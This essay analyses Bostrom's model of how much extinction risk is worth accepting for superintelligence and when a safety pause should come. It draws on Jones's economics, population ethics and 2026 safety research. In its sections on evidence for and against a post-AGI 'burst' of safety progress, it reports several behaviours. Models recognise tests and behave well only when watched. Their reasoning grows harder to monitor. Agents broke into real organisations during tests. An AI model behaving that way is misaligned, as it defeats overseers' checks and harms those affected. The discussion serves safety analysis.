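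Bostrom's wording partly excuses the critic. His tables of these thresholds have the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", and his abstract describes high catastrophe probabilities as "often worth accepting".

Launching immediately also looks better when the only alternative is never launching than it would if people could wait. At a 90 per cent risk, an immediate launch gives an expected 140 years of life, compared with 40 without a launch. If safety work could first reduce the risk to 50 per cent, the expected figure would be 700 years, minus any expected years lost by waiting. A risk threshold based on comparing launching now with never launching is therefore not an argument against a pause.

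The threshold also gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Some people care less about more distant years, even if they are sure to live to see them. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one today. The 40 years are then worth about 18 present years and the 1,400 about 33, so the threshold falls from 97 per cent to 44. Bostrom's results with the same discount rate agree. He finds that if safety never improves, people should launch at once when the risk is 20 per cent and never launch when it is 50 per cent.

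Discounting future years affects the acceptable risk much more than caution about gambling does. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die. Bostrom allows for this in later models by letting each extra year add less value than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics. Someone with these preferences would accept at most a 40 per cent risk of death to double their remaining years. They would still accept a 93 per cent risk for the prospect of 1,400 years if they did not discount future years.

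### Growth against extinction

In Bostrom's simple model, the case for launching rests on longer life. Jones's 2024 article, *The AI Dilemma*, began with economic growth instead. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but brings the same risk of extinction each year. How long it should run depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

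An example shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, with no growth otherwise, and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values an average American's remaining life at about 180 times a year's consumption. Spread over 40 years, that makes each year of life worth 4.5 times what the person consumes in it.

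Running the AI for one more year raises consumption in every later year by a tenth, but it also brings a 1 per cent chance of losing all those years. If a year of life is worth 4.5 times the consumption in it, the expected loss is 0.045 years of consumption for each later year. The gain of 0.1 is larger, so the planner should carry on. But as people get richer, they gain less from each further increase in consumption and have a better life to lose. The planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times the consumption in it, because the expected loss then equals the gain from growth.

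How soon that happens depends on how much less an extra dollar means to someone who is already rich. The table gives results for three assumptions. They illustrate the mechanism and are not Jones's own estimates.

| When income doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by | Years the planner runs the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 55 | 245-fold | 42% |
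| Three-quarters | 7 | 2-fold | 7% |
| Seven-eighths | 4 | 1.4-fold | 4% |

All three planners face the same AI and the same yearly danger. The first accepts a 42 per cent chance of extinction because, for him, doubling consumption always adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. For the other two, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. The first planner's choice is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If it were 2 per cent instead of 1, he would stop after five years.

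Jones uses the middle assumption in his 2025 paper. Under that assumption, and with the value of life used here, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only 22 per cent better than it is now. Someone choosing between a single dangerous launch and no launch should accept at most an 18 per cent risk of extinction in return for it. On the third assumption the limit is 10 per cent, which is no higher than many researchers' estimates of the risk.

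Longer life can justify more risk than higher consumption because each extra year adds the value of a whole year, while extra consumption within the same year adds little. If AI doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80 without changing their incomes, all three planners should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 50 per cent. For higher consumption alone, the first planner would accept that risk only if consumption rose nearly a hundredfold, and the other two would never accept it.

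Jones's 2024 article found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, a result he later described as surprising. The benefit and the danger are then of the same kind, since both affect whether people now alive go on living. His conclusion and Bostrom's therefore both depend on the medical prediction that AI will extend lives. If AI made people rich but didn't lengthen their lives, they should tolerate much less risk, at least if their wellbeing has an upper limit.

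### What it is worth paying to reduce the risk

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will develop AI and asks instead how much society should spend on making it less dangerous. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000.

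Not all of that is worth spending, because money may not remove the danger. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction about ten years from now. He assumes that no amount of spending could remove half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety each year for the decade. With a starting risk of 0.5 per cent, the figure is 8.3 per cent.

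Across many simulations with different assumptions, the justified spending averages more than 8 per cent of GDP, and in most cases it is at least 1 per cent. Jones reaches these figures without placing any value on future generations.

For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. He concedes there is little reason to think this was the right amount. His figures for how much safety spending can reduce the risk are also largely guesswork. In some of his scenarios, where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend is nothing.

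One economist finds large risks worth taking and also wants to spend a large share of national income on reducing a small one. These positions are consistent, because a patient who would accept a 30 per cent risk of dying in surgery would still pay a great deal for a surgeon who could reduce it to 20 per cent. The threshold is the highest risk he should take if he has no other choice, and it doesn't measure how much a lower risk is worth to him.

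The longer people would live if superintelligence succeeds, the more expected life each percentage point of extinction risk takes away. Jones counts only the life that people can expect today, so each point takes away about 0.4 years per person. If success would give each person 1,400 years, each point would take away 14. The people who expect most from superintelligence therefore have the strongest reason to make it safer.

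Spending money on safety also has an advantage over a pause, because it doesn't require a delay during which people die. If ten billion dollars could improve safety as much as a year's delay, a planner who counts the lives of existing people should spend the money first. The case for a pause rests on whatever safety work more funding can't speed up.

### Outcomes worse than death

The discussion so far has assumed that a launch leaves everyone either dead or living well. Critics of Bostrom's paper describe a third possibility, in which people survive but would be better off dead. They worry less about an AI that kills everyone than about one that faithfully serves a few powerful people, who could then keep everybody else in permanent servitude. The medicine that would let people live for 1,400 years could also make their suffering last that long.

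Bostrom's formula cannot include the risk of a life worse than death, because it requires a positive weight for the quality of life after a launch. If a life of servitude lasted 1,400 years and was as bad as an ordinary life is good, each percentage point of this risk would count as much as two points of extinction risk. If it was ten times as bad, each point would count as much as eleven, and a 9 per cent chance of it would make never launching the better choice even with no risk of extinction. If it was a hundred times as bad, a 1 per cent chance would be enough.

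Readers disagreed about how likely this is. Some argued that no one would have an economic reason to enslave people once machines did every job better, and that a ruler who was selfish but not cruel would lose little by being generous. Others replied that people have often sought power over others for its own sake, and that a few cruel rulers would be enough for it to happen.

Bostrom confines his paper to considerations that most educated people would not find outlandish. One reader took this to exclude fates worse than death, although torture and slavery are familiar from history and easier to imagine than the end of ageing. Refusing to launch superintelligence wouldn't rule out such fates, since people can build tyrannies without it. To include them fairly, a planner would need to compare their probability with and without a launch. They would count against launching only if it made them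 more likely or made the tyranny harder to escape.

### If only some people receive the long life

The threshold of 97.1 per cent assumes that everyone who survives gets 1,400 years. One critic asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 40.0005 years, compared with 40 without a launch, and the highest risk of extinction that would not reduce average life expectancy would be roughly 1 in 80,000.

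Less extreme cases are more informative. Suppose that 3 per cent of people, about 250 million, get 1,400 years and everyone else keeps 40. The average after success is

(0.03 × 1,400) + (0.97 × 40) = 80.8 years

and the threshold is 1 − 40/80.8, or about 50 per cent.

| Share of people who get 1,400 years | Average life expectancy after success | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 years | 97% |
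| 30% | 448 years | 91% |
| 10% | 176 years | 77% |
| 3% | 81 years | 50% |
| 1% | 54 years | 25% |

The threshold remains high even when nearly everyone misses out on longer life, because the long lives are so long that a few of them double the average. A planner who looked only at the average would accept a 50 per cent chance of killing eight billion people to benefit 250 million. The other 97 per cent would face that danger and gain nothing, so if they thought only of themselves, they should refuse any risk at all.

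If extra years matter less to someone who already has many, unequal access lowers the threshold further. When the value of extra years diminishes at the rate Bostrom takes from health economics, and without discounting, the threshold falls from 50 to about 28 per cent if 3 per cent of people have access, but only from 97 to 93 per cent if everyone does.

Someone who defends the 1,400 years for everyone has to argue that treatment would become cheap. Superintelligence might well make it cheap by doing the work that now makes medicine expensive. Any lasting exclusion would then be political, and a government could try to prevent it by guaranteeing access before the launch. Without that guarantee, the people who would miss out have little reason to accept the average as a measure of their interests.

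### A risk to everyone, or certain death for most

The most awkward objection is that Bostrom's formula treats a chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of that share of the population. He usually describes the catastrophe probability as the chance that everybody dies, but in footnote 21 he says that it could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 per cent of people both leave each person, on average, with 3 per cent of 1,400 years.

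A critic asks readers to consider the second case on its own, in which a launch would certainly kill about eight billion people and the remaining 250 million would live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the launch passes the test. The critic expects nearly everyone to find this horrifying. He argues that the first case is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. If people would reject the certain death of 97 per cent, they should also reject a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone.

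The same reasoning applies at lower risks, and to Jones's planner as well as Bostrom's. A 30 per cent risk of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of about 2.5 billion people.

Besides denying that the 97 per cent marks an acceptable risk, Bostrom argued that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if both have the same measurable consequences. He also noted that choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone equal chances but very unequal results, since some would die at once and others would live for centuries. Many egalitarians object to unequal results as well as unequal chances.

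The first reply is weaker. The critic's case doesn't require anyone to kill people deliberately, because the deaths could be a side effect of the launch, as they are in the footnote. A developer who launches a system knowing that it will kill most people is also doing more than allowing progress to continue. The second reply is right that if everyone dies, nobody gains at anyone else's expense, and the critic admitted that he had overlooked this difference. But it only gives egalitarians a reason to prefer the risk of extinction to the certain deaths, and they could still find both intolerable.

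Bostrom argues in the conclusion of his paper that the tolerable chance of building a misaligned superintelligence, one with the wrong goals, could be higher than 97 per cent and plausibly as high as 100, because such a system might not kill everyone. If it killed half of humanity on average, the catastrophe probability would be only 50 per cent even if the system was certain to be misaligned.

This works only if the survivors still receive their 1,400 good years from a system that doesn't share human goals. The formula includes that assumption, since it counts the full 1,400 years for everyone who isn't killed. If the survivors had only their ordinary 40 years, launching a system certain to be misaligned would lower life expectancy no matter how few people it killed.

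## Why might the best pause come close to human-level AI?

To work out when a launch would be best, Bostrom first assumes that safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year, regardless of which systems researchers can study. But he doubts that progress would be so even, because a year of work on the system a developer is about to launch should achieve more than a year of work on its weaker predecessors. If that is right, the timing of a pause matters as well as its length.

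He therefore splits the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 runs from today until a developer could deploy full AGI, and a pause during it means holding back the research that would produce AGI. Phase 2 is any further delay that people choose before launching the finished system.

### Why safety research might speed up

During Phase 1, researchers can study earlier systems, develop theories and devise methods that they hope will still work on more capable AI. But they don't yet know which algorithms and designs will produce AGI, so they can't test their methods on it. Bostrom expects moderate progress in this phase.

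Once AGI exists, researchers can run it in a restricted environment, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and build in ways to oversee it. They can also use it for safety research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", but thinks it would soon fade because researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

He turns this expectation into a schedule. The rates are assumptions, and he doesn't derive them from data.

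| Time since AGI became available | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Share removed over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years (3.6 months) | 70% | 30% |
| Next year | 25% | 25% |
| Next 5 years | 5% or 10% | 23% or 41% |
| After that | 2% | No end date |

In the first 1.3 years, researchers remove nearly half of the risk that remained when AGI arrived. At a steady 5 per cent a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

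### How long the pause would last

Bostrom calculates the best pause for eight scenarios. They vary in when AGI arrives (immediately or after 5, 10 or 20 years) and in how much of the remaining risk safety research removes each year until then (5 or 10 per cent). He discounts future years at 3 per cent, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, and allows for some aversion to risk.

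In Bostrom's fourth scenario, AGI arrives in five years. Research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year until then, and does so again for five years after the burst. The pauses below are Bostrom's, and the risks follow from his schedule.

| Risk if AGI could launch today | Risk when AGI arrives | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 3.6 months | 8% |
| 50% | 30% | 1.3 years | 15% |
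| 80% | 47% | 3.0 years | 21% |

In this scenario, the best policy is to launch as soon as AGI exists if the starting risk is 1 per cent, and to pause for 4.9 years if it is 99 per cent.

A longer Phase 1 generally makes the pause shorter, because more of the safety work happens before AGI arrives. If AGI is 20 years away and research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, even a starting risk of 99 per cent falls to about 12 per cent by then, and the best pause is only 3.6 months.

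These calculations treat the arrival date of AGI as fixed. Bostrom then supposes that the planner can also speed up Phase 1, so AGI could in principle arrive immediately. In the fourth scenario, this changes the best launch date for the two lower starting risks.

| Starting risk | Best launch if AGI takes five years | Best launch if the planner can hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | In 5.3 years, at 8% risk | In 1.3 years, at 10% risk |
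| 50% | In 6.3 years, at 15% risk | In 4.1 years, at 20% risk |
| 80% | In 8 years, at 21% risk | In 8 years, at 21% risk |

Hurrying makes the launch somewhat more dangerous, because researchers lose some years of ordinary safety work, but people reach the launch years sooner and still get the benefit of the burst. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, the planner who hurries also pauses longer, 1.3 years instead of 3.6 months, because less of the safety work is done when AGI arrives.

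Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", like a ship that crosses the open sea quickly and then docks slowly. He offers the phrase as a possible practical conclusion of the paper.

Some readers noticed Bostrom's support for faster AI development but not the pause he recommends. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development, praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration. The article describes the recommended pause as lasting "perhaps weeks to months", not years. That fits Bostrom's results for lower starting risks, but when the starting risk is 50 per cent or more, the best pause in most of his scenarios is over a year.

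The case for hurrying also depends on the model's assumption that the burst is just as large if developers rush to AGI as if they take five years. In practice, a rush could leave fewer trained safety researchers, fewer secure facilities and less theory to apply once the system exists. If hurrying made the burst smaller, some of the gain from launching early would disappear.

### What makes the pauses so short

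Pausing is better than not pausing in 44 of the 56 cases that Bostrom calculates with a fixed date for AGI. In 32 of those, the best pause lasts 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which his assumed periods end.

This happens because the stopping risk depends on the pace of research. The planner should wait until the risk is very low while research is fast, but accept a higher risk once research slows, so the stopping risk jumps at the end of each period. In the first scenario, AGI is available immediately and progress is 5 per cent a year for the five years after the burst. Applying the formula in Bostrom's appendix with the same discount rate and quality of life, but without risk aversion, gives these values.

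| Time since AGI became available | Progress per year | Stopping risk |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 3% |
| Next year | 25% | 12% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 37% |
| After that | 2% | 53% |

Suppose that launching the system would at first carry a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone. The planner waits as long as the risk is above the stopping risk, which is initially 12 per cent. The risk falls to 35 per cent after 3.6 months and to 26 per cent after 1.3 years. Research then slows down, which raises the stopping risk to 37 per cent. The planner now launches at once, with a one-in-four chance of killing everyone, although the system is no safer than it was the day before.

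The best pause is 1.3 years for any starting risk between about 22 and 71 per cent. Risk aversion lowers the stopping risks, which lengthens some pauses. At a starting risk of 80 per cent, for example, the best pause in this scenario is about 3.5 years without risk aversion and 6.3 years with it.

The pause is short partly because Bostrom is optimistic about the first 1.3 years and pessimistic about what follows. Changing either assumption makes the pause longer. The table keeps the starting risk at 50 per cent and leaves out risk aversion.

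| Safety progress once AGI exists | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's first scenario | 1.3 years | 26% |
| The same, but 25% a year lasts five years instead of one | 4.1 years | 12% |
| No burst, and 5% a year throughout | 5.7 years | 37% |

A pause of about a year is best only if research goes very well for about a year and then slows sharply. If the fast progress lasted longer, the planner would have reason to keep waiting and would launch a much safer system. If it never came, the planner would wait for years to reduce the risk to a level that is still very high.

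Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers. The general argument for pausing when safety work is most productive doesn't depend on them, but the claim that the pause should be brief does.

### Letting test results decide

In Bostrom's testing model, which replaces the fixed date with a series of safety tests, the planner doesn't know at first how dangerous the system is. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk of causing a catastrophe.

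If AGI is available immediately, the first test comes after about ten weeks. By then, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50 to 40 per cent. The planner's estimate of the risk falls to about 24 per cent if the system passes and rises to about 64 per cent if it fails. The planner then decides whether to launch or wait for more safety work and another test.

For the fourth scenario, Bostrom compares the best policy using tests with the best fixed pause.

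| | Fixed pause | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average pause | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| Average risk at launch | 15.1% | 11.5% |

Testing doubles the average pause here, but the length varies greatly with how dangerous the system is. On average, the launch comes after 4.7 months if the starting risk is 1 per cent and after 5.6 years if it is 99 per cent.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. In the second scenario they shorten it from 6.3 to 4.2 years on average, and the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. The pause is shorter because the planner can release systems that keep passing, rather than holding back every system for years in case it is one of the terrible ones.

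The planner's overall prospects improve only slightly, by 1.7 per cent in the fourth scenario. Bostrom attributes this partly to having made the tests rare and insensitive. If AGI is available immediately and the burst gives way to progress of 5 per cent a year, his rule allows only two tests in the first 1.3 years, a third after about 20 months, and a fourth after six years, far fewer than a real developer would run.

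A strict time limit would undo much of this benefit. If a law ended every pause after 18 months, developers could still launch a system early if it kept passing its tests, but at 18 months they would have to launch even a system that kept failing. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

### Evidence for a burst

In 2026, several research teams reported that AI systems could speed up safety work, which is one of the two reasons to expect a burst. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the model's scores on several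 safety tests at once without making it less capable.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a safety test that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents ideas from human researchers at the start didn't improve the results. Anthropic, which did the research, says its automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent.

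Other work suggests the same. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated agent that reduced flattery, political bias and some kinds of safeguard failure with little human help. Anthropic also built agents to study how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers. This problem is closer to that of supervising a superintelligence, where humans would be the weaker party.

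These results make it more plausible that AGI would do a lot of useful safety research in its first few months, but they provide little evidence about the rate of 70 per cent a year. Researchers already knew how to measure the ten failures, so the agents had a score to improve. Nobody has a comparable score for the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone. A model can also do much better on a test of deception without an equal drop in its chance of deceiving people when the stakes are high.

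Existing systems produced these gains, so at least part of the burst may come before AGI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that leading models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can help safety research as much. If they can, safety progress should speed up during Phase 1, and less risk would remain to be removed when AGI arrives. A pause slightly before AGI could then achieve much of what Bostrom expects from one just after it.

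### Evidence against a burst

The other reason to expect a burst is that researchers would have the real system to study, but the evidence from 2026 is less encouraging here. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour, even though its researchers had full access to the models.

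They found no single cause of the incidents, but they found that biased reasoning had declined over time across the company's released models, which they suspect was due to changes in training. They also added new tests, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by attacking targets it isn't permitted to attack. This supports Bostrom's view that researchers learn things from real systems that they could not have learned from theory. But these lessons came from accidents, and an accident with a much more capable system might be catastrophic.

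AI systems also become harder to study if researchers can see less of their reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and developers read it for signs of dangerous intentions. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. If that trend continues, researchers may understand an AGI less well than today's models, even with unlimited access to it.

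Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so an unsafe system could pass by behaving well only when it expects a test. In the example of the first test, a pass lowers the planner's estimate of the risk from 40 to 24 per cent. If half of the systems that should have failed passed anyway, a pass would lower it only to 34 per cent. A planner who didn't know about the false passes would launch too early.

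Using AGI to do the safety research has a similar weakness. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective than those of single agents but less aligned with what people wanted. A developer might put thousands of agents to work during a pause and get a lot of research that nobody can fully trust. People would have to check it, and an AGI can't speed up their checking as easily as it can the research.

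There is good evidence that AI can speed up work on problems researchers already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence that access to a system reveals its worst behaviour in time. A planner who accepted this would assume slower research progress than Bostrom does for the first 1.3 years. The best pause could then be longer than his, though if research achieved almost nothing, it would be best to launch immediately or never.

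### The case for a late slowdown

Support for a late pause doesn't depend on Bostrom's figures. Some people who worry about AI think that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could halve the risk by greatly increasing the total amount of safety work. This estimate is more cautious than Bostrom's schedule, in which researchers halve the risk in little more than a year.

Halving the risk would justify the delay in many cases. Under the break-even rule, a five-year slowdown has to reduce the risk by a little under 4 percentage points, and halving the risk does this whenever the starting risk is above about 7.5 per cent. Someone who expects even a well-timed delay to remove only a tiny part of the risk would reject the slowdown under the same rule.

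Supporters of a slowdown also have a reason to keep it short. They put the chance of a war, a pandemic or some other major shock at around 1 per cent a year, and fear that less careful people might then end up developing AI. Starting the slowdown later means fewer years of exposure to this risk.

Dario Amodei asked for an extra year or two in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. A year or two is close to the 1.3 years Bostrom's planner often chooses, and long enough to include the entire burst Bostrom assumes.

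One reason to wait until AI is close to human level is that researchers may learn more during a late pause than an early one, while pauses of the same length delay the benefits of superintelligence equally. In Bostrom's fourth scenario, a year of pausing in Phase 1 removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk, while the first year after AGI arrives removes about 43 per cent.

### The case against waiting until AGI

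One of Bostrom's readers compared the strategy to speeding towards a cliff and braking at the last moment. The comparison doesn't fit the model, in which the planner knows where the edge is, but it describes the real situation reasonably well, because the arrival of AGI could be hard to date. Systems may surpass people at programming long before they match them at managing a laboratory, so a developer waiting for an unmistakable AGI might not notice that the time to pause had come.

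Missing the best time to pause would usually do more harm than pausing too soon. In the fourth scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent, a developer who failed to pause would launch at a risk of 30 per cent instead of 15. A developer who paused a year too early would delay the benefits by a year, during which about 0.8 per cent of people would die and safety research would continue at its ordinary pace. So someone unsure when AGI will arrive has a reason to begin the pause early, if they can still extend it when the burst comes.

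Competition is also likely to be strongest at that point, because a finished AGI would be worth more to its owner, and to the owner's government, than any earlier system. Bostrom says the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals. A lead of four months would cover the first part of the burst, when research removes 30 per cent of the risk. To stay paused through the following year of fast progress, the developer would need its rivals to agree when they had the most to gain by refusing.

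Keeping an AGI for study could also be dangerous. In Bostrom's model, a misaligned system can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it. But Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, as did an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A more capable system might also break out of a test, with far worse results.

Suppose that keeping an AGI for research carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. In the first scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent, a pause of 1.3 years would add less than 3 percentage points of risk, while research would reduce the launch risk by 24 points. Another five years would add nearly 10 points, while research would remove only 6. This risk is a reason to keep the pause short once the AGI exists, but also a reason to pause before building it.

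Bostrom also considers the danger that systems close to AGI could make the world less safe by helping people develop biological weapons or by making war more likely. If the yearly risk of death doubled when AGI became available, the best pause in the fourth scenario at a starting risk of 80 per cent would fall from 3.0 years to 1.3. He treats this as a reason to launch sooner, but governments could also reduce this danger by restricting near-AGI systems or stopping before building them.

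Some critics would prefer to pause earlier because they think AI tools without much autonomy could already help people reason better, coordinate and govern themselves, and that a wiser society would make fewer bad gambles. On this view, a pause well before AGI allows progress that Bostrom leaves out, since he counts only research that makes the AI itself safer.

### Is late 2026 close enough?

If the best time to pause is near human-level AI, people need to know whether that time has come. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He sees similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. These gains, together with the results on automated safety research, suggest that part of what Bostrom expects from Phase 2 has already begun.

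AI that can write most of a company's code is still far from matching people across nearly all intellectual work. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on problems that people had chosen and defined, and the researchers claim only that automating safety work on such problems may soon be practical. By the standard of full AGI, late 2026 is probably still in Phase 1, though perhaps near its end.

How close the best pause comes to human-level AI depends on whether AGI will be an improved version of today's models or need a new design, which nobody can know yet. If it is an improved version, researchers can already study something close to the final system, and a pause now would bring much of the benefit of one at AGI. If it needs a new design, much of what they learned during a pause now might not apply, and they would need another pause later.

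As AGI gets closer, Bostrom's advice to hurry becomes less important relative to his advice to pause. Hurrying can prevent up to 20 years of ordinary deaths when AGI is 20 years away, but at most a year or two of them when AGI is that close. A pause of 1.3 years would still remove nearly half of the remaining risk if his schedule is right. Someone who accepts his model and thinks AGI is almost here has little reason to go faster and should prepare to slow down.

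## Does the limit survive concern for future generations?

Bostrom calculates every pause length without counting people who haven't been born yet. If a launch kills everyone, his models include the eight billion deaths but not the loss of the generations that would have followed. A limit of a few years would be much less convincing if it depended on that omission.

### Why count only particular people?

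Person-affecting views start from the idea that nothing can make the world better unless it makes somebody better off. Gustaf Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, notes that this idea is intuitively very appealing but has been severely criticized. Part of its appeal is that it seems to avoid Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. If every extra happy life improves the world, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Someone who counts only benefits to particular people can deny this conclusion, because the extra people would have missed nothing if they had never existed.

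Ordinary decisions about having children support the same view. If a couple could have a happy child but decide not to, nobody is worse off. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley discusses a principle of neutrality, which says that when all else is equal, people may create someone who would have a good life but don't have to. He observes that declining to create a person looks like a victimless crime, but also that the person's life could have contained love, knowledge and everything else that makes existing lives worth living.

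In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a person-affecting view by asking whether any particular person could object to an act out of self-interest. A stranger could object to a passer-by leaving him to drown, but if nobody creates a happy person, no such person exists to object.

These views also make fewer demands. A utilitarian who adds up all possible lives may have to create happy strangers instead of helping existing people, or accept great sacrifices for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Many people find these obligations harder to believe in than neutrality.

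### When the launch date changes who is born

A different launch date would lead to different people being born. Each person comes from one particular sperm and egg, and even small changes in daily life lead couples to conceive at different moments. A few generations after a launch in 2035, almost nobody alive would probably also have existed if the launch had come in 2040.

Suppose the early launch leaves future generations with short, bleak lives that are still worth living, while the later launch would have led to long, happy ones. The people born after the early launch can't complain that it made them worse off, because they would not have existed otherwise. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. On a narrow person-affecting view, which compares how the same person fares in each outcome, these bleak lives do not count against launching early.

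*My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* traces the problem to the premises that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing. Together they imply that creating barely happy people is no worse than creating different people who would be very happy, and that creating miserable people isn't bad.

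Pummer's question avoids the last of these results, because a person who exists only to suffer could object. A wide person-affecting view also counts how good future lives are, whoever lives them, so it can imply that the early launch is wrong. But if the quality of a future life matters regardless of who lives it, it is hard to explain why an additional happy life should count for nothing, and the view may again lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

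### Extinction without victims

Most people find it even harder to accept that extinction might not matter in itself. The contented last generation that freely chose to have no children was one example. *Against Person Affecting Views* (2009) uses a harsher one, in which everyone alive is sterilised. People are unhappy about it but carry on with their lives, and humanity dies out. The essay concludes that what ultimately matters is the world as a whole, not only the particular people in it.

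A failed launch would be very different from either case, because it would kill eight billion people who want to live. Every person-affecting view condemns that. Person-affecting and impersonal views disagree about how much worse it is to kill everyone than nearly everyone. On Bostrom's count, a catastrophe that kills 100 per cent of people is about 1 per cent worse than one that kills 99 per cent. On the impersonal view it is vastly worse, because the 80 million survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild and have descendants.

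### People who will exist anyway

A person-affecting view can also include people who haven't been born yet. A launch in 2045 could kill a child born in 2030 as well as her mother, and the child will exist whether the planner decides in 2045 to launch or to wait.

If AGI is 20 years away, roughly two and a half billion people born between now and then will be alive when it arrives, making up more than a quarter of the world's population. They are added to the count if it covers everyone who will exist anyway, rather than only people alive today. Including them favours a longer pause, because they will all be under 20, with most of their lives ahead of them and little chance of dying in any given year. If AGI arrives in a year or two, including people born before then makes hardly any difference.

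Philosophers sometimes call people who will exist whatever we choose "necessary people". A comment under a forum post by H.F. suggests that the possibility of very large future populations of necessary people may dominate even person-affecting views. The comment gives no argument, and the point is weak when the choice is about a launch date. People born after the launch will exist only if humanity survives it, and a different date would produce different people. They count as necessary only if one treats each generation as a group, regardless of who belongs to it.

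Counting only the living also raises the worry that the launch would never come. One of Bostrom's readers imagined running the model again every year. Suppose it recommends a three-year wait today. A year later, newborn children have replaced people who died, and the average person still has 40 years left. The reader feared that the model would then recommend another three-year wait, and do the same every year after that.

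That doesn't happen in Bostrom's models, because researchers have made the system safer in the meantime. A new population with the same life expectancy has the same stopping risk, so the remaining wait is now two years. There is a smaller inconsistency, though. If the planner counted only the people alive at the start, their death rate would rise each year as they aged, so they would want a somewhat earlier launch than a population that included the children born since.

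### The dispute over the premise

Bostrom's paper appeared on LessWrong, a forum run by Oliver Habryka, who argued that the paper's premise determines the answer before the calculations begin. If humanity should gamble as much as it takes on immortality for people now alive, and only AI can provide it, then humanity should gamble everything on AI. He added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality. If they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

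The argument about earlier generations is weaker than it looks, because even Bostrom's simplest model would not have justified gambling on a really slim chance. It rules out any gamble with less than a 2.9 per cent chance of success. But if some past generation had found a gamble with a one-in-ten chance, the model would have justified taking it, and most people alive today would be glad that generation had refused.

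The premise also does not determine how long a pause should be. In Bostrom's first timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. If that share is 10 per cent, the best wait is 8.1 months at a starting risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years at 50 per cent. The premise makes the deaths during a pause of people now alive comparable in importance to extinction, which keeps most of the recommended waits well within a human lifetime.

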